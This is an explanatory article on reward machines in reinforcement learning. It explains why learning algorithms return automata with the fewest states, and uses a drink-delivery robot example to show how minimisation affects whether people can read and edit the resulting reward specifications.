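# Minimal automata and human-readable automata in reward learning

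## What is a reward automaton, and what makes one minimal?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by giving it numerical rewards and letting it work out which behaviour earns the most. A reward automaton is a finite-state machine that determines those rewards from the sequence of events so far. It has a finite set of states and is in exactly one at any moment. Each event either moves it to another state or leaves it in the same one, and the reward depends on both the state and the event. Engineers can write such a machine by hand to describe a task. A program can also learn one from records of an agent's actions and rewards, and most such programs return a machine with the fewest states needed to fit the records.

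### Why some rewards need a memory

Much of reinforcement learning theory relies on the Markov assumption, under which the reward for a step depends only on the agent's current situation and action. Many ordinary tasks violate this assumption. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it beforehand. The robot's situation at delivery looks the same whether or not someone asked, so the reward has to depend on the history. Reaching a goal can pose the same problem. Rewarding the agent for every moment at the goal gives it a reason to stay there, so a designer who wants the goal reached once has to reward only the first arrival, and the agent's current situation may not show whether an arrival is the first.

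Standard learning algorithms attach a value to each situation, so they cannot directly use a reward that depends on history. The usual fix is to add a summary of the relevant history to the situation. Finding a good summary by hand takes "considerable cleverness", so Bacchus and colleagues generated it automatically from formulas in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "at some time in the past". A finite-state machine can hold the same summary in its states. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again.

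The most common kind of reward automaton is the reward machine, which gives a reward on each transition. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, who invented it, define it in *Reward Machines* (2020) using a list of events that matter to the task, such as picking up coffee or standing in the office. A labelling function maps each step the agent takes to the set of events that occurred in it, which may be empty. The machine has a finite set of states, including a start state. Its transition function takes the current state and the step's events and gives the next state, while its reward function takes the same inputs and gives a number. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a simple reward machine. In their general version, a state supplies a reward function over the environment instead of a number. Many definitions add terminal states, where the episode ends. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and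 Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for unrecoverable failure.

In the general version, one state is enough for any reward that obeys the Markov assumption. No finite machine can count without limit, so none can represent a reward that depends on the exact number of visits to a place.

### A machine for delivering drinks

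For example, a robot in an office building might have a labelling function that detects three events: coffee, tea and office. The robot earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the office carrying a drink, and nothing after that. Picking up a second drink changes nothing. A person drawing this task as an automaton might well use four states. The table below shows the next state and the reward for each transition.

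| Current state | coffee | tea | office |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | carrying coffee, 0 | carrying tea, 0 | start, 0 |
| carrying coffee | carrying coffee, 0 | carrying coffee, 0 | done, 1 |
| carrying tea | carrying tea, 0 | carrying tea, 0 | done, 1 |
| done | done, 0 | done, 0 | done, 0 |

Suppose the events are office, tea, coffee, office, office. The machine stays in *start* on the first office visit because the robot is empty-handed, moves to *carrying tea* when the robot picks up tea, and stays there when the robot picks up coffee. It moves to *done* on the second office visit and stays there on the third. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.

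A trace is a sequence of events together with the rewards it brought, as defined in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019). Real traces also contain steps in which nothing relevant happens. In a coffee-only version of the task, Parac and colleagues follow a robot through a trace of five entries, three of them empty. Empty steps don't change the drink machine's state, so the example omits them.

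A machine is consistent with a trace if it turns the trace's events into exactly the trace's rewards, and consistent with a sample, meaning a finite set of traces, if it does this for every trace in the set. Some learners use other information. Parac and colleagues label each trace as a goal, a dead end or incomplete, and count a machine as valid for the trace if it finishes in the matching kind of state. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) uses comparisons between sequences, and a consistent machine reproduces all of them.

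Automata theory already has names for the forms a reward automaton can take. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) accepts or rejects a sequence depending on the state the sequence ends in. A Moore machine attaches an output to each state, while a Mealy machine attaches one to each transition, so its output depends on the latest event as well as the state. As Xu and colleagues point out, a reward machine is a Mealy machine whose outputs are numbers.

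A machine's form affects its number of states. As a Moore machine, the drink task needs a fifth state, "just delivered", with output 1, because the "done" state has output 0. State counts can therefore be compared only between machines of the same form. Researchers do convert between forms. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* converts hand-written reward machines into Moore machines before learning them, then converts the results back.

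### Two senses of "minimal"

In automata textbooks, a minimal machine is the result of merging all equivalent states in an existing machine. Two states are equivalent if every continuation earns the same rewards from both. Xu and colleagues write this as A[v](λ) = A[w](λ) for every event sequence λ, where A[v] is the machine A started in state v. The minimal machine gives the same rewards as the original on every sequence, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. In the drink machine, the states for carrying coffee and carrying tea are equivalent. The corresponding states in the mining task of *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* are not, because gold earns the agent 1 and platinum earns 1.1.

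A learner works from a finite sample rather than a known machine that it could simplify. It looks for the smallest consistent automaton, which is the machine with the fewest states that fits the sample. This automaton may behave quite differently from the true machine outside the sample.

The five-event trace above shows this. A one-state machine cannot fit the trace, because the office event earns 0 twice and 1 once, but a two-state machine can. In any two-state machine that fits, only the start state gives 0 for the office. The office visits before and after the delivery both earn 0, so the machine must be back in its start state once the drink has arrived. It therefore gives a second reward of 1 if the robot repeats the round, whereas the true machine never gives a second reward.

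There are also many of these two-state machines. With rewards limited to 0 and 1, sixty-four of them fit the trace, and no two agree on all sequences. Most of the variety comes from table cells that the trace never uses. Fill those cells with the dullest entry (stay put, reward 0) and four machines remain:

- One rewards coffee deliveries and ignores tea.
- One rewards tea deliveries and ignores coffee.
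- One ignores drinks altogether and rewards every second visit to the office.
- In the last, either an office visit or a coffee makes the next office visit worth 1, and a tea cancels this.

A person would describe these as four different tasks, yet each has two states and fits the data perfectly.

Adding data reduces the number of smallest automata that fit it, but slowly. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013) includes the word "non-unique" in its definition of the search for a smallest consistent DFA. In *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016) measured how often a sample has more than one. They generated random samples for target sizes from 5 to 12 states and searched each sample for all of its smallest consistent DFAs, leaving out those that differed only in unused transitions. With five strings per state, 77%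 to 100% of samples had more than one smallest DFA, depending on the target size. The range fell to 25% to 52% with ten strings per state and 5% to 20% with twenty-five.

Some reward machines cannot be told apart by any amount of data from the environment. Xu and colleagues had a simulated car learn a task with right-of-way rules. The car had to stop for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and never stop on priority roads, and it earned a reward of 1 for reaching the destination lawfully. In one typical run, the learned machine differed from the one the researchers had drawn. The two gave the same rewards for every event sequence that could occur in that environment, so more driving could not have distinguished them.

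A learner therefore needs a rule for choosing among consistent machines. One such rule is to choose a machine with the fewest states, regardless of how easy it is for a person to read. Several machines can tie, and the choice may then depend on which one the search program finds first.

### What "readable" can mean

Researchers commonly present reward automata as easy to understand. Parac and colleagues call a reward machine's structure interpretable and explain that each state encodes the agent's progress toward the goal. *RM-VLM* (2026) describes reward machines as "expressive, interpretable specifications" of a task. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) draw four small machines and describe the state as a memory of which subgoals the agent has completed. These claims are about the notation as a whole. They are plausible for a drawing with a handful of well-named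 states, but they don't help decide which of two consistent machines is more readable.

An experiment can measure readability by how accurately and quickly a person can say what a machine does, find an error in it or change it. The drink machine shows how these tasks differ. A reader asked to predict the rewards for the events tea, office, coffee, office should answer 0, 1, 0, 0. If the building's owner wanted tea to earn only half as much reward as coffee, finding the error would mean noticing the 1 in the row for carrying tea, and editing the machine would mean changing that 1 to 0.5. The edit is this easy, with only one cell to change, because tea has its own row.

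Matching states to subtasks is a separate criterion. A subtask is a stage that a person would name and treat as separate, such as "fetch the tea", and the test is whether the machine has a corresponding state. A machine can predict rewards well and still do poorly on this test. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that must collect a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere to earn its reward. The smallest reward machine that predicts the rewards has two states, "toilet not reached" and "toilet reached". The key has no state because it affects where the agent can go but never affects the reward directly. Wu and colleagues object that the agent needs to keep track of the key to learn the route. A person reading the machine to find out what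 the task involves would also miss the key.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed tests of this sort outside automata research. People would predict a model's output from an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. The paper distinguished such experiments from proxies, which are formal measures that need no human subjects, such as sparsity or, for a machine, its number of states. Doshi-Velez and Kim held that a proxy is most appropriate once experiments on people have validated it.

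It is less clear whether the choice of task matters much. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, and measured accuracy, response time and satisfaction. People had to predict a recommendation, verify one, or judge whether a changed input would alter its correctness. The same kinds of complexity made all three tasks harder. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of recommendations for groups, found larger differences between tasks. People took nearly two minutes on average to answer questions about changed inputs, compared with about fifty seconds for prediction and under forty for spotting errors. They were most accurate at spotting errors, but those questions had only two possible answers, so guessing was easier.

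The findings are compatible, since one task can be harder than another while the same features of an explanation help with both. But neither study used automata or asked anyone to edit anything, so a result about predicting rewards from a machine may not apply to repairing it.

Most learning algorithms return the reward automaton with the fewest states that fits the data. Does that automaton also make it easiest for people to predict rewards, find mistakes, make changes and recognise the subtasks they would name themselves?

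## Why do learners return the machine with the fewest states?

Most learners count states because the count determines where the search starts and when it stops. Making the machine readable to people is a much less common reason. The search is easiest to follow in JIRP (Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies), which Xu and colleagues designed for an agent that receives rewards but has no description of its task.

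### How JIRP searches

JIRP starts with a hypothesis, its current guess at the reward machine. For each of the machine's states, it keeps a separate table of action values, which estimate how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. The agent acts for one episode, using the table for whichever state the hypothesis is in, while JIRP records the events and rewards as a trace. JIRP then runs the hypothesis on the same events. If its rewards match the recorded ones, training continues. If they differ anywhere, JIRP adds the trace to a stored sample as a counterexample, finds a smallest machine consistent with the whole sample, and resets the action values.

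Finding the machine with the fewest states is hard. Even deciding whether a sample has a consistent Mealy machine with at most k states is NP-complete, as Xu and colleagues point out, citing a 1978 result by E. M. Gold. A program can quickly check a proposed machine against the sample, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. JIRP therefore uses a SAT solver. It builds a formula that has a solution exactly when some machine with k states fits the sample, starting with k = 1 and raising k by one until there is a solution. That k is the minimum because every smaller value has failed.

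Xu and colleagues state what the formula has to achieve and leave its variables to earlier work. Lutz, Wittbold and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection via Discrete Optimization*, write out such an encoding for DFAs, following one that Biermann and Feldman devised in 1972. Their variables for accepting states become variables for rewards in a reward machine, which gives three families of true-or-false variables:

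- d(q, a, q′) is true if event a moves the machine from state q to state q′.
- o(q, a, r) is true if event a earns reward r in state q.
- x(w, q) is true if the machine is in state q after the prefix w. A prefix is the first few events of a trace in the sample, and the empty prefix counts as one.

The constraints make these variables describe a real machine that fits the data:

1. For every state and event, exactly one d and exactly one o are true.
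2. The machine is in the start state after the empty prefix, and in exactly one state after every other prefix.
3. If x(w, q) and d(q, a, q′) are true, then x(wa, q′) is true, where wa is the prefix w followed by event a.
4. If x(w, q) is true and the sample shows reward r for event a after w, then o(q, a, r) is true.

The fourth constraint connects the machine to the rewards. If the same event earns 0 after one prefix and 1 after another, the two prefixes cannot lead to the same state. Lutz and colleagues use the numbers 0 and 1 instead of true and false, so they write the third constraint as the inequality x(w, q) + d(q, a, q′) − 1 ≤ x(wa, q′).

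### The drink task, one trace at a time

The table shows how the number of states rises in the drink-delivery robot example as each row adds traces to the sample. The last column counts the different machines that tie for smallest. Rewards are limited to 0 and 1, and machines that differ only in the names of their states count as one.

| Traces added | Rewards | Fewest states | Machines tied |
|---|---|---|---|
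| coffee, office | 0, 1 | | |
| tea, office | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| office | 0 | 2 | 64 |
| coffee, office, office | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 32 |
| coffee, office, coffee, office | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 3,888 |

One state is enough for the first two traces. The machine pays 1 for every office visit and nothing for drinks.

Then the robot enters the office empty-handed and earns 0. A one-state machine can no longer fit the observed rewards, so the formula for k = 1 has no solution. With two states, the start state gives a reward of 0 for entering the office, but the states after coffee and after tea must each give 1. Neither can be the start state, so both must be the second state, which merges "carrying coffee" and "carrying tea" into "carrying".

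The trace coffee, office, office adds an unrewarded office visit after a delivery. As with the earlier five-event trace, a two-state machine fits, with "done" merged into "start".

The last trace rules out that merger. Every two-state machine that fits the earlier traces moves from "start" to "carrying" at the second coffee, as it did at the first, and then gives a reward of 1 at the office, where the trace shows 0. The formula for k = 2 therefore has no solution. With k = 3 the formula has 72 variables (27 for transitions, 18 for rewards and 27 for the nine prefixes), and the solver can satisfy it with the states "start", "carrying" and "done".

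These three states are the only possible division of the stages in the sample. The state after a delivery cannot be "carrying", which gives a reward of 1 for the office, or "start", from which a coffee leads to "carrying". Tea must also lead to "carrying", since no other state gives a reward for the office. Much of the table is still open, and the extra state has made it larger, so the number of tied machines rises from 32 to 3,888. Filling every entirely free entry with "stay put" and a reward of 0, as before, leaves two machines. One gives no further reward after the first delivery. In the other, a coffee after delivery leads back to "start", so a robot that then picks up another coffee can earn a second reward. Ruling out that machine would take another counterexample, such as coffee, office, coffee, coffee, office with rewards 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.

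To save time, Xu and colleagues shrank the machines in their experiments with an adapted version of a merging method called RPNI instead of a solver. The method starts with a tree that has one state for every prefix, tries to merge pairs of states, and undoes any merge that contradicts the sample. When there are no merges left to try, it sends all missing transitions to an extra sink state with an arbitrary fixed reward. This takes polynomial time but does not guarantee the fewest states.

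The tree for the full drink sample has nine states. If the method tries merging each state with the earliest one first, it ends with four states ("start", "carrying", "done" and a sink), one more than the minimum. A robot that picks up tea while carrying coffee enters the sink and never leaves. A robot that visits the office again after a delivery returns to "start" and can earn another reward. Both behaviours are wrong but consistent with the sample.

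Even with the shortcut, JIRP learned optimal behaviour in the simulated driving task within 100,000 training steps, while two rival methods still received almost no reward after two million. This result provides little evidence about whether the machines were the smallest possible, and none about whether a person could follow them.

### Learning from comparisons

JIRP can use only the traces the agent produces. REMAP, the algorithm in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, chooses sequences and sends queries about them to a teacher, which may be a person or a program. In a preference query, the teacher reports which of two sequences has the higher value, or that they tie. For a reward machine, the value is the reward for the last event. In an equivalence query, REMAP proposes a whole machine. The teacher either confirms it or returns a sequence for which the machine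 gives the wrong value, along with the correct value.

REMAP records its findings in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each possible continuation. Each cell holds a variable, because the teacher's comparisons don't give numbers. When the teacher declares two sequences equal, REMAP replaces their two variables with one. It treats prefixes with matching rows as the same state. REMAP extends the table until it meets two conditions: each event leads from a known row to a known row, and matching rows still match after one more event. A constraint solver then picks numbers that satisfy all the comparisons.

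In the drink task, the teacher ranks the sequence "coffee, office" above "office" alone. The row for "coffee" therefore differs from the row for the empty prefix in the "office" column, and REMAP makes them separate states. The states reached after "coffee" and "tea" are equivalent, so their rows never differ and no comparison could lead REMAP to separate them.

REMAP returns a minimal machine because its proposal has exactly one state for each distinct row in the table, and no machine consistent with the teacher's answers can have fewer. If two rows differ, the teacher's answers distinguish their prefixes on some continuation, so any machine that agrees with those answers must put the prefixes in different states. Each counterexample shows that the proposal has too few states, or that some of its values are still unsettled or wrong. If the minimal machine has n states and there are v possible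 values, REMAP needs at most n + v − 1 equivalence queries. REMAP learns Moore machines. The smallest one for the drink task has four states ("start", "carrying", "just delivered" and "done") and two values, so five equivalence queries would always be enough.

If the teacher can check equivalence exactly, the two senses of "minimal" coincide. REMAP's final machine is the smallest that fits its data, and it is also the true machine with all equivalent states merged.

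The proof assumes a teacher who never answers inconsistently and can tell whether a proposed machine is right on every possible sequence. In the experiments, each teacher was a program that already had the correct machine for one of 14 tasks in two grid worlds. Six of these hand-written machines allowed two different transitions when two events happened at once, so the researchers first added a state to handle that case. They also tried a weaker teacher, which checked each proposed machine only on random sequences. Over 100 runs per task, the chance of recovering the correct machine approached 1 as the number of sequences grew. The researchers argue for preference queries partly because people find comparisons easier than numbers, but they tested no human teachers and left inconsistent answers to future work.

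### Minimised or only capped

Not every learner minimises. Some take a maximum number of states from the user and accept any suitable machine within it.

*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) presents ISA, a method that learns a subgoal automaton. This automaton has one state for success, one for failure, and transitions labelled with logical formulas about events. ISA guarantees the fewest states but takes the maximum number of transitions between any two states as an input. It represents the automaton as a logic program and finds the rules with ILASP, a system that learns logic programs from examples. The rules must, for instance, take every trace that reached the goal to the success state. As in JIRP, a trace that the current automaton gets wrong triggers a new search.

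Toro Icarte and colleagues built a learner for tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* describes it as a discrete optimisation method that takes a maximum machine size as given. According to the same paper, a Bayesian method by Topper and colleagues needs the exact number of states.

Two recent SAT methods by the same team learn without seeing any rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) starts from an expert's action probabilities. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different event sequences, the sequences must lead to different machine states. The method turns each such pair into a constraint and raises the number of states from one until a machine fits, so it returns a machine with the fewest states that satisfy the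 constraints. It then works out rewards that would make the expert's behaviour optimal.

In the follow-up paper, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) do not tell the learner which places count as which events, so it has to learn the labelling function together with the machine. Their stated goal is a machine with the fewest states, but their SAT problem does not favour machines with fewer states. It uses a number of states set in advance, for which an upper bound is enough.

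Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, extend JIRP to robots whose sensors misidentify events. With wrong labels, there may be no machine that fits, so the search could add states indefinitely. They still raise the number of states, k, as JIRP does, but recommend a maximum, after which the learner goes back to its last valid machine.

| Learner | What it learns from | Number of states |
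|---|---|---|
| JIRP with a SAT solver (Xu and colleagues) | events and rewards | minimised |
| JIRP with state merging (Xu and colleagues) | events and rewards | reduced, with no guarantee |
| Verginis and colleagues | uncertain events and rewards | minimised, with an optional cap |
| REMAP | comparisons and counterexamples | minimised |
| ISA (Furelos-Blanco and colleagues) | events and whether the task succeeded or failed | minimised |
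| Toro Icarte and colleagues | traces from partially observed tasks | capped |
| Shehab and colleagues, 2025 | an expert's action probabilities after event sequences | minimised |
| Shehab and colleagues, 2026 | an expert's action probabilities after raw state sequences | capped |

### The reasons researchers give

The most practical reason for keeping machines small is that larger ones take more computation to find. With the drink task's three events and two rewards, there are 8 possible tables with one state, 4,096 with two, about 10 million with three and about 69 billion with four. A SAT solver doesn't try every table, but its formula also grows with the number of states. Lutz and colleagues calculate that the number of constraints in their encoding grows with the product of the number of events, the number of prefixes and the square of the number of states. If the search starts from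 one state, the solver has to process the large formulas only if the small ones fail. Even so, Xu and colleagues found that the approach does not scale to large problems. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues reduced the work further with symmetry breaking, which stops the search from considering the same automaton repeatedly.

Larger machines can also need more data. In Shehab and colleagues' 2025 method, event sequences are guaranteed to be long enough if their length reaches the number of places in the environment times the square of the maximum number of machine states. For a patrol task with 16 places and at most four states, that length is 256 events, though sequences of up to six were enough in practice.

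A second reason is generalisation. A tree with one state for every prefix fits any consistent sample but predicts nothing beyond it. Merging states makes the machine apply what it has recorded after one history to others. Xu and colleagues call requiring the smallest machine an Occam's razor strategy, and their proof that JIRP eventually learns optimal behaviour depends on it. The true machine always fits the sample, so a smallest consistent machine cannot have more states than the true one. Only finitely many machines are that small, and each counterexample permanently rules out at least the current hypothesis. JIRP must therefore eventually stop changing its hypothesis, and with long enough episodes it can stop only at a machine that gives the right rewards on every sequence the agent can produce.

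The guarantee holds in the limit, and the experiments were far from meeting its conditions. The proof requires episodes of 2^(m+1) × (n+1) − 1 steps, where m is the number of situations in the environment and n is the number of states in the true machine. For the 108-cell office grid, that is more than 2^109 steps, while Xu and colleagues used 1,000.

The argument can also use a measure other than the number of states, provided that only finitely many machines score as low as the true one or lower. For example, the number of states plus a penalty for confusing transitions would work, although the required episode length might change. A designer could therefore keep this kind of guarantee while choosing machines by a measure that takes readers into account.

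Small machines don't always generalise well. Lutz and colleagues looked for unusual sequences in unlabelled data by finding a smallest DFA that accepts roughly as many sequences as the expected number of anomalies. They tested this method on step-by-step plans for seven household goals, mixing in plans for other goals as anomalies. The search began at two states and stopped there every time, because two states were always enough to accept the required number of plans. But the resulting DFAs did not always pick out the right plans. Their F1 scores, which combine missed anomalies and false alarms into one number, ranged from 0.46 to a perfect 1.00.

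A third reason is that duplicate states don't help the agent. JIRP keeps one table of action values for each machine state, so every extra state adds a table. Xu and colleagues proved that equivalent states have identical optimal action values, so separate tables for carrying coffee and carrying tea would end up with the same numbers. A duplicate is less of a drawback than it may seem, because JIRP updates every table after every step. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues list four possible benefits of their automata, all for the agent rather than a human reader: easier learning, better exploration, transfer between tasks, and memory in partially observed environments.

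Lutz and colleagues do give legibility as a reason. They require the fewest states "to ensure high interpretability in the sense of Occam's razor", because "smaller models are generally easier to understand than larger ones". They support this claim by citing two earlier papers, and their own experiments measured running time and detection accuracy. Xu and colleagues use Occam's razor for a different claim, that the learner reaches the right machine, and they prove it.

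Lutz and colleagues also recognise that the number of states isn't enough to choose an automaton. An automaton can be hard to understand if it has too many different transitions, they write, and several automata may fit the same data. They add penalties meant to make the drawing less cluttered, and show four automata learned from one dataset under different settings, each defining a different model. They see no clear best among the four and leave the choice to the user.

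Many machines can tie in this way when data are scarce. Shehab and colleagues tested their 2026 method on a warehouse task in which a robot had to carry goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. When the method was given only sequences of up to three steps, more than 150,000 labelled machines fitted the data, all within the same size limit. The learner then chose further sequences on which about half of a group of candidate machines disagreed with the other half. With groups of 100, only the true machine and renamed versions of it remained in all 15 trials by the time the sequences were 12 steps long.

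When several machines fit an expert's behaviour, choosing the smallest can also select an unhelpful one. In one block-stacking task from the 2025 paper by Shehab and colleagues, a robot had to build two arrangements in order without passing through a forbidden one. The true machine had four states, including one for success and one for having passed through the forbidden arrangement. More than 1,000 four-state machines fitted the expert's behaviour, but only one three-state machine did, not counting copies with the states renamed. The three-state machine used the same state for success and failure, and it still fitted because the expert acted at random after both.

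## Which subtasks does minimisation merge?

Minimisation merges subtasks when the same rewards can follow them, regardless of how the agent reached them or what a person would call them. For the drink-delivery robot, "carrying coffee" and "carrying tea" become a single state. A learner with a small sample may also merge stages that lead to different rewards, such as "start" and "done", because no trace in the sample shows the difference. The resulting automaton then gives some wrong rewards.

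### Equivalent histories

The definition of equivalent states requires a known machine, but a similar definition applies to event histories without one. Two event sequences, u and w, are equivalent if, for every continuation λ, the events in λ earn the same rewards after u as after w.

This adapts the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a standard result about machines that accept or reject sequences. In the reward version, the smallest machine that is correct on all sequences has exactly one state for each class of equivalent histories. The drink task has three classes: the robot has not yet picked up a drink, is carrying one, or has delivered one. The histories "tea", "coffee, tea" and "office, coffee" are all in the class for carrying a drink.

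The definition depends only on what can happen next. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe automaton states as indicating which subgoals the agent has achieved and which remain. A minimal machine always preserves what remains to be done for a reward, but it preserves what the agent has achieved only where that affects later rewards. For example, its "carrying" state shows that going to the office will earn a reward, but not which drink the robot fetched.

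### Splitting the drink machine into groups

Partition refinement finds the equivalent states of a known machine by starting with large groups and splitting them. The first round puts two states in the same group if every event gives the same reward in both. Each later round splits a group if some event leads from its members to different groups. The process stops when a round splits no groups, and each remaining group becomes one state of the minimal machine.

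| Round | What the round compares | Groups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reward for each event | {start, done}, {carrying coffee, carrying tea} |
| 2 | group that each event leads to | {start}, {done}, {carrying coffee, carrying tea} |
| 3 | group that each event leads to | no change |

"Start" and "done" begin together because neither gives a reward for any single event. They separate in the second round, since a coffee leads from "start" to the carrying group but leaves the machine in "done". The two carrying states never separate. From either of them, picking up another drink leads back to the carrying group and entering the office leads to "done". The minimal machine has three states:

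| Current state | coffee | tea | office |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | carrying, 0 | carrying, 0 | start, 0 |
| carrying | carrying, 0 | carrying, 0 | done, 1 |
| done | done, 0 | done, 0 | done, 0 |

States still in the same group after k rounds earn the same rewards on every continuation of up to k events. "Start" and "done" agree on all single events but differ on "coffee, office", which earns 0, 1 from "start" and 0, 0 from "done". Every round before the last adds at least one group, so a machine with n states needs at most n − 1 rounds of splitting. So if two states differ on any continuation, they differ on one of at most n − 1 events.

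The rewards have to match exactly. If tea earned 0.99 instead of 1, the first round would separate the carrying states and the minimal machine would have four states. A difference that matters far more to people in the office, such as a colleague being unable to drink coffee, has no effect unless it changes a reward.

### Why more reward data cannot separate coffee from tea

The distinction between the two drinks cannot come from rewards in this task. To prove this, we run the four-state machine M and the three-state machine N on the same events. N starts in the state that stands for the group containing M's starting state. Every event preserves this match, because a given event moves all members of a group to the same group. All members of a group also earn the same reward for a given event, so M and N give the same reward at every step of every sequence.

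A sample therefore fits M exactly when it fits N. A learner that chooses the automaton with the fewest states will never return M, however many traces it collects, because N is smaller and fits the same traces. A learner with another rule might return M, but it would have done the same if N had produced the data. The extra state would come from the rule, which acts as a prior, rather than from the rewards.

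The proof also covers comparisons that a teacher derives from the rewards, whether for the last event, as in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, or for the whole sequence. A person might still rank a coffee delivery above a tea delivery. That answer would separate the two states, but only because it describes a different task, and the learner would return a machine in which coffee earns more.

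### What other evidence could do it

Demonstrations give limited help in telling merged subtasks apart. Shehab and colleagues (2025) call two reward machines policy-equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour after every event history, and note that machines with identical rewards are always policy-equivalent. Their expert maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. This objective has only one optimal policy, so an expert who cares only about it acts identically with coffee and with tea. Their 2026 method identifies machines only up to the same kind of equivalence.

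A demonstrator who cares about something besides the reward could reveal the difference. For instance, a person might walk more slowly with a full cup of tea, and the method would then put the two histories in different states. But the method assumes that the behaviour is optimal for some reward, so it would look for rewards that explain the slow walking. The learned machine would distinguish the drinks but misrepresent the robot's rewards.

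Naming the subtasks is a more direct way to keep them separate. Suppose someone labels each step of a trace with the current subtask, such as "carrying tea", and the learner has to reproduce the label as well as the reward. The two carrying states now give different outputs, so partition refinement separates them in the first round. The result is still minimal, but among machines that output both the labels and the rewards.

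Rewards from a second task can have the same effect. Suppose the robot sometimes has a task in which only coffee earns a reward. If we write the rewards for the two tasks as a pair, with the ordinary task first, reaching the office earns (1, 1) from "carrying coffee" and (1, 0) from "carrying tea", so the two states are no longer merged. The proof above shows only that the states can't be separated using rewards from the task in which both drinks earn the same.

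Instructions could suggest either a separate state for tea, as in "If you have tea, take it to the office", or the merged state, as in "bring a drink to the office".

### Harmless merges and mistaken ones

Merging the two carrying states does not change the reward on any sequence. However, the two-state machine for the early drink traces wrongly merged "start" with "done" because there was too little data.

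A reviewer can't tell from the drawing alone which kind of merge has happened, and the two kinds need different remedies. Collecting more traces will eventually separate "start" from "done" if the robot can make a second delivery, but it will never separate coffee from tea. If the reviewer wants separate states for the drinks, someone has to supply names or another preference. It is a more serious error to dismiss the merger of "start" and "done" as drawing style, because the reviewer would then approve a reward that encourages endless deliveries.

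One test is to take two histories that lead to the same state and look for a continuation that should earn different rewards after each. For the empty history and "coffee, office", one such continuation is "coffee, office", which should earn 0, 1 after the first and 0, 0 after the second. For "coffee" and "tea" there is none. If the intended task needs at most four states, the reviewer can settle any pair by checking the 27 three-event continuations. The reviewer has to know the intended rewards, since the sample has no rewards for sequences the robot has never tried.

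In some environments, a mistaken merge may also never be detected. For example, a building might have a single cup, which the robot can fill once and cannot take back after delivering it. No drink event can follow a delivery there, so the two-state machine gives the right reward on every sequence that can occur. JIRP's guarantee covers only such sequences, so JIRP could keep the two-state machine for ever. If someone later bought a second cup, the robot would earn a second reward for delivering it. A reviewer who expects the machine to be used elsewhere should therefore test sequences that cannot occur in the training environment.

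### When merging coffee with tea helps

"Carrying a drink" is a natural idea, and arguably describes the task better than two separate stages do. Someone who sees one state for coffee and another for tea may reasonably assume that the robot should treat them differently. They would have to compare the two rows cell by cell to find out that it shouldn't.

The saving grows with the number of alternatives. With ten kinds of drink, a machine with a separate carrying state for each has 12 states, while the minimal machine still has three. With ten drink events and the office event, the larger machine's transition table has 132 cells and the minimal machine's has 33.

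Xu and colleagues describe a faster version of JIRP that also uses equivalence. It copies action values from states in the old hypothesis to equivalent states in the new one, so the agent doesn't have to relearn them.

Simulations in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) support grouping by future reward in a broader setting. The paper uses a similar criterion to group situations in an environment rather than states of a reward automaton. In one example, an agent in a three-by-three grid earns a reward for entering the right-hand column. Grouping the cells by column leaves three states, which are still enough to predict the reward sequence for any series of moves. A coarser grouping puts all nine cells into one state. The agent can still learn to move right, which is always the best action, but it can no longer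 predict when the reward will come.

Lehnert and colleagues then changed the rewarded column and moved a barrier. The grouping by column still worked, while the single state was useless because the best direction now depended on the column. This is good evidence that equal future rewards are a sensible basis for merging. However, the study tested no people, so it isn't evidence about readers, and the advantage lasts only while states grouped together still have equal future rewards in the new task. If a later task rewarded just one cell in a column, grouping by column would fail, just as the merged "carrying" state fails once tea and coffee earn different rewards.

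### When separate states are worth keeping

The clearest case is a change to only one of the merged stages. Halving the reward for tea takes one change in the four-state machine. In the three-state machine, changing the 1 to 0.5 in the "carrying" row would halve the reward for coffee too. The editor has to realise that a new state is necessary, then add a row of three cells for it and redirect the tea entry in the "start" row, which makes four cells to write in all.

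The merged machine is easier to edit when a change affects both drinks. Doubling the reward for every delivery takes one change instead of two, which removes the risk of updating only one drink. Adding juice as a third drink takes three new cells in the merged machine, compared with eight if juice gets its own carrying state. The better machine for editing therefore depends on which changes people are likely to want, and these can't be inferred from the current task's rewards.

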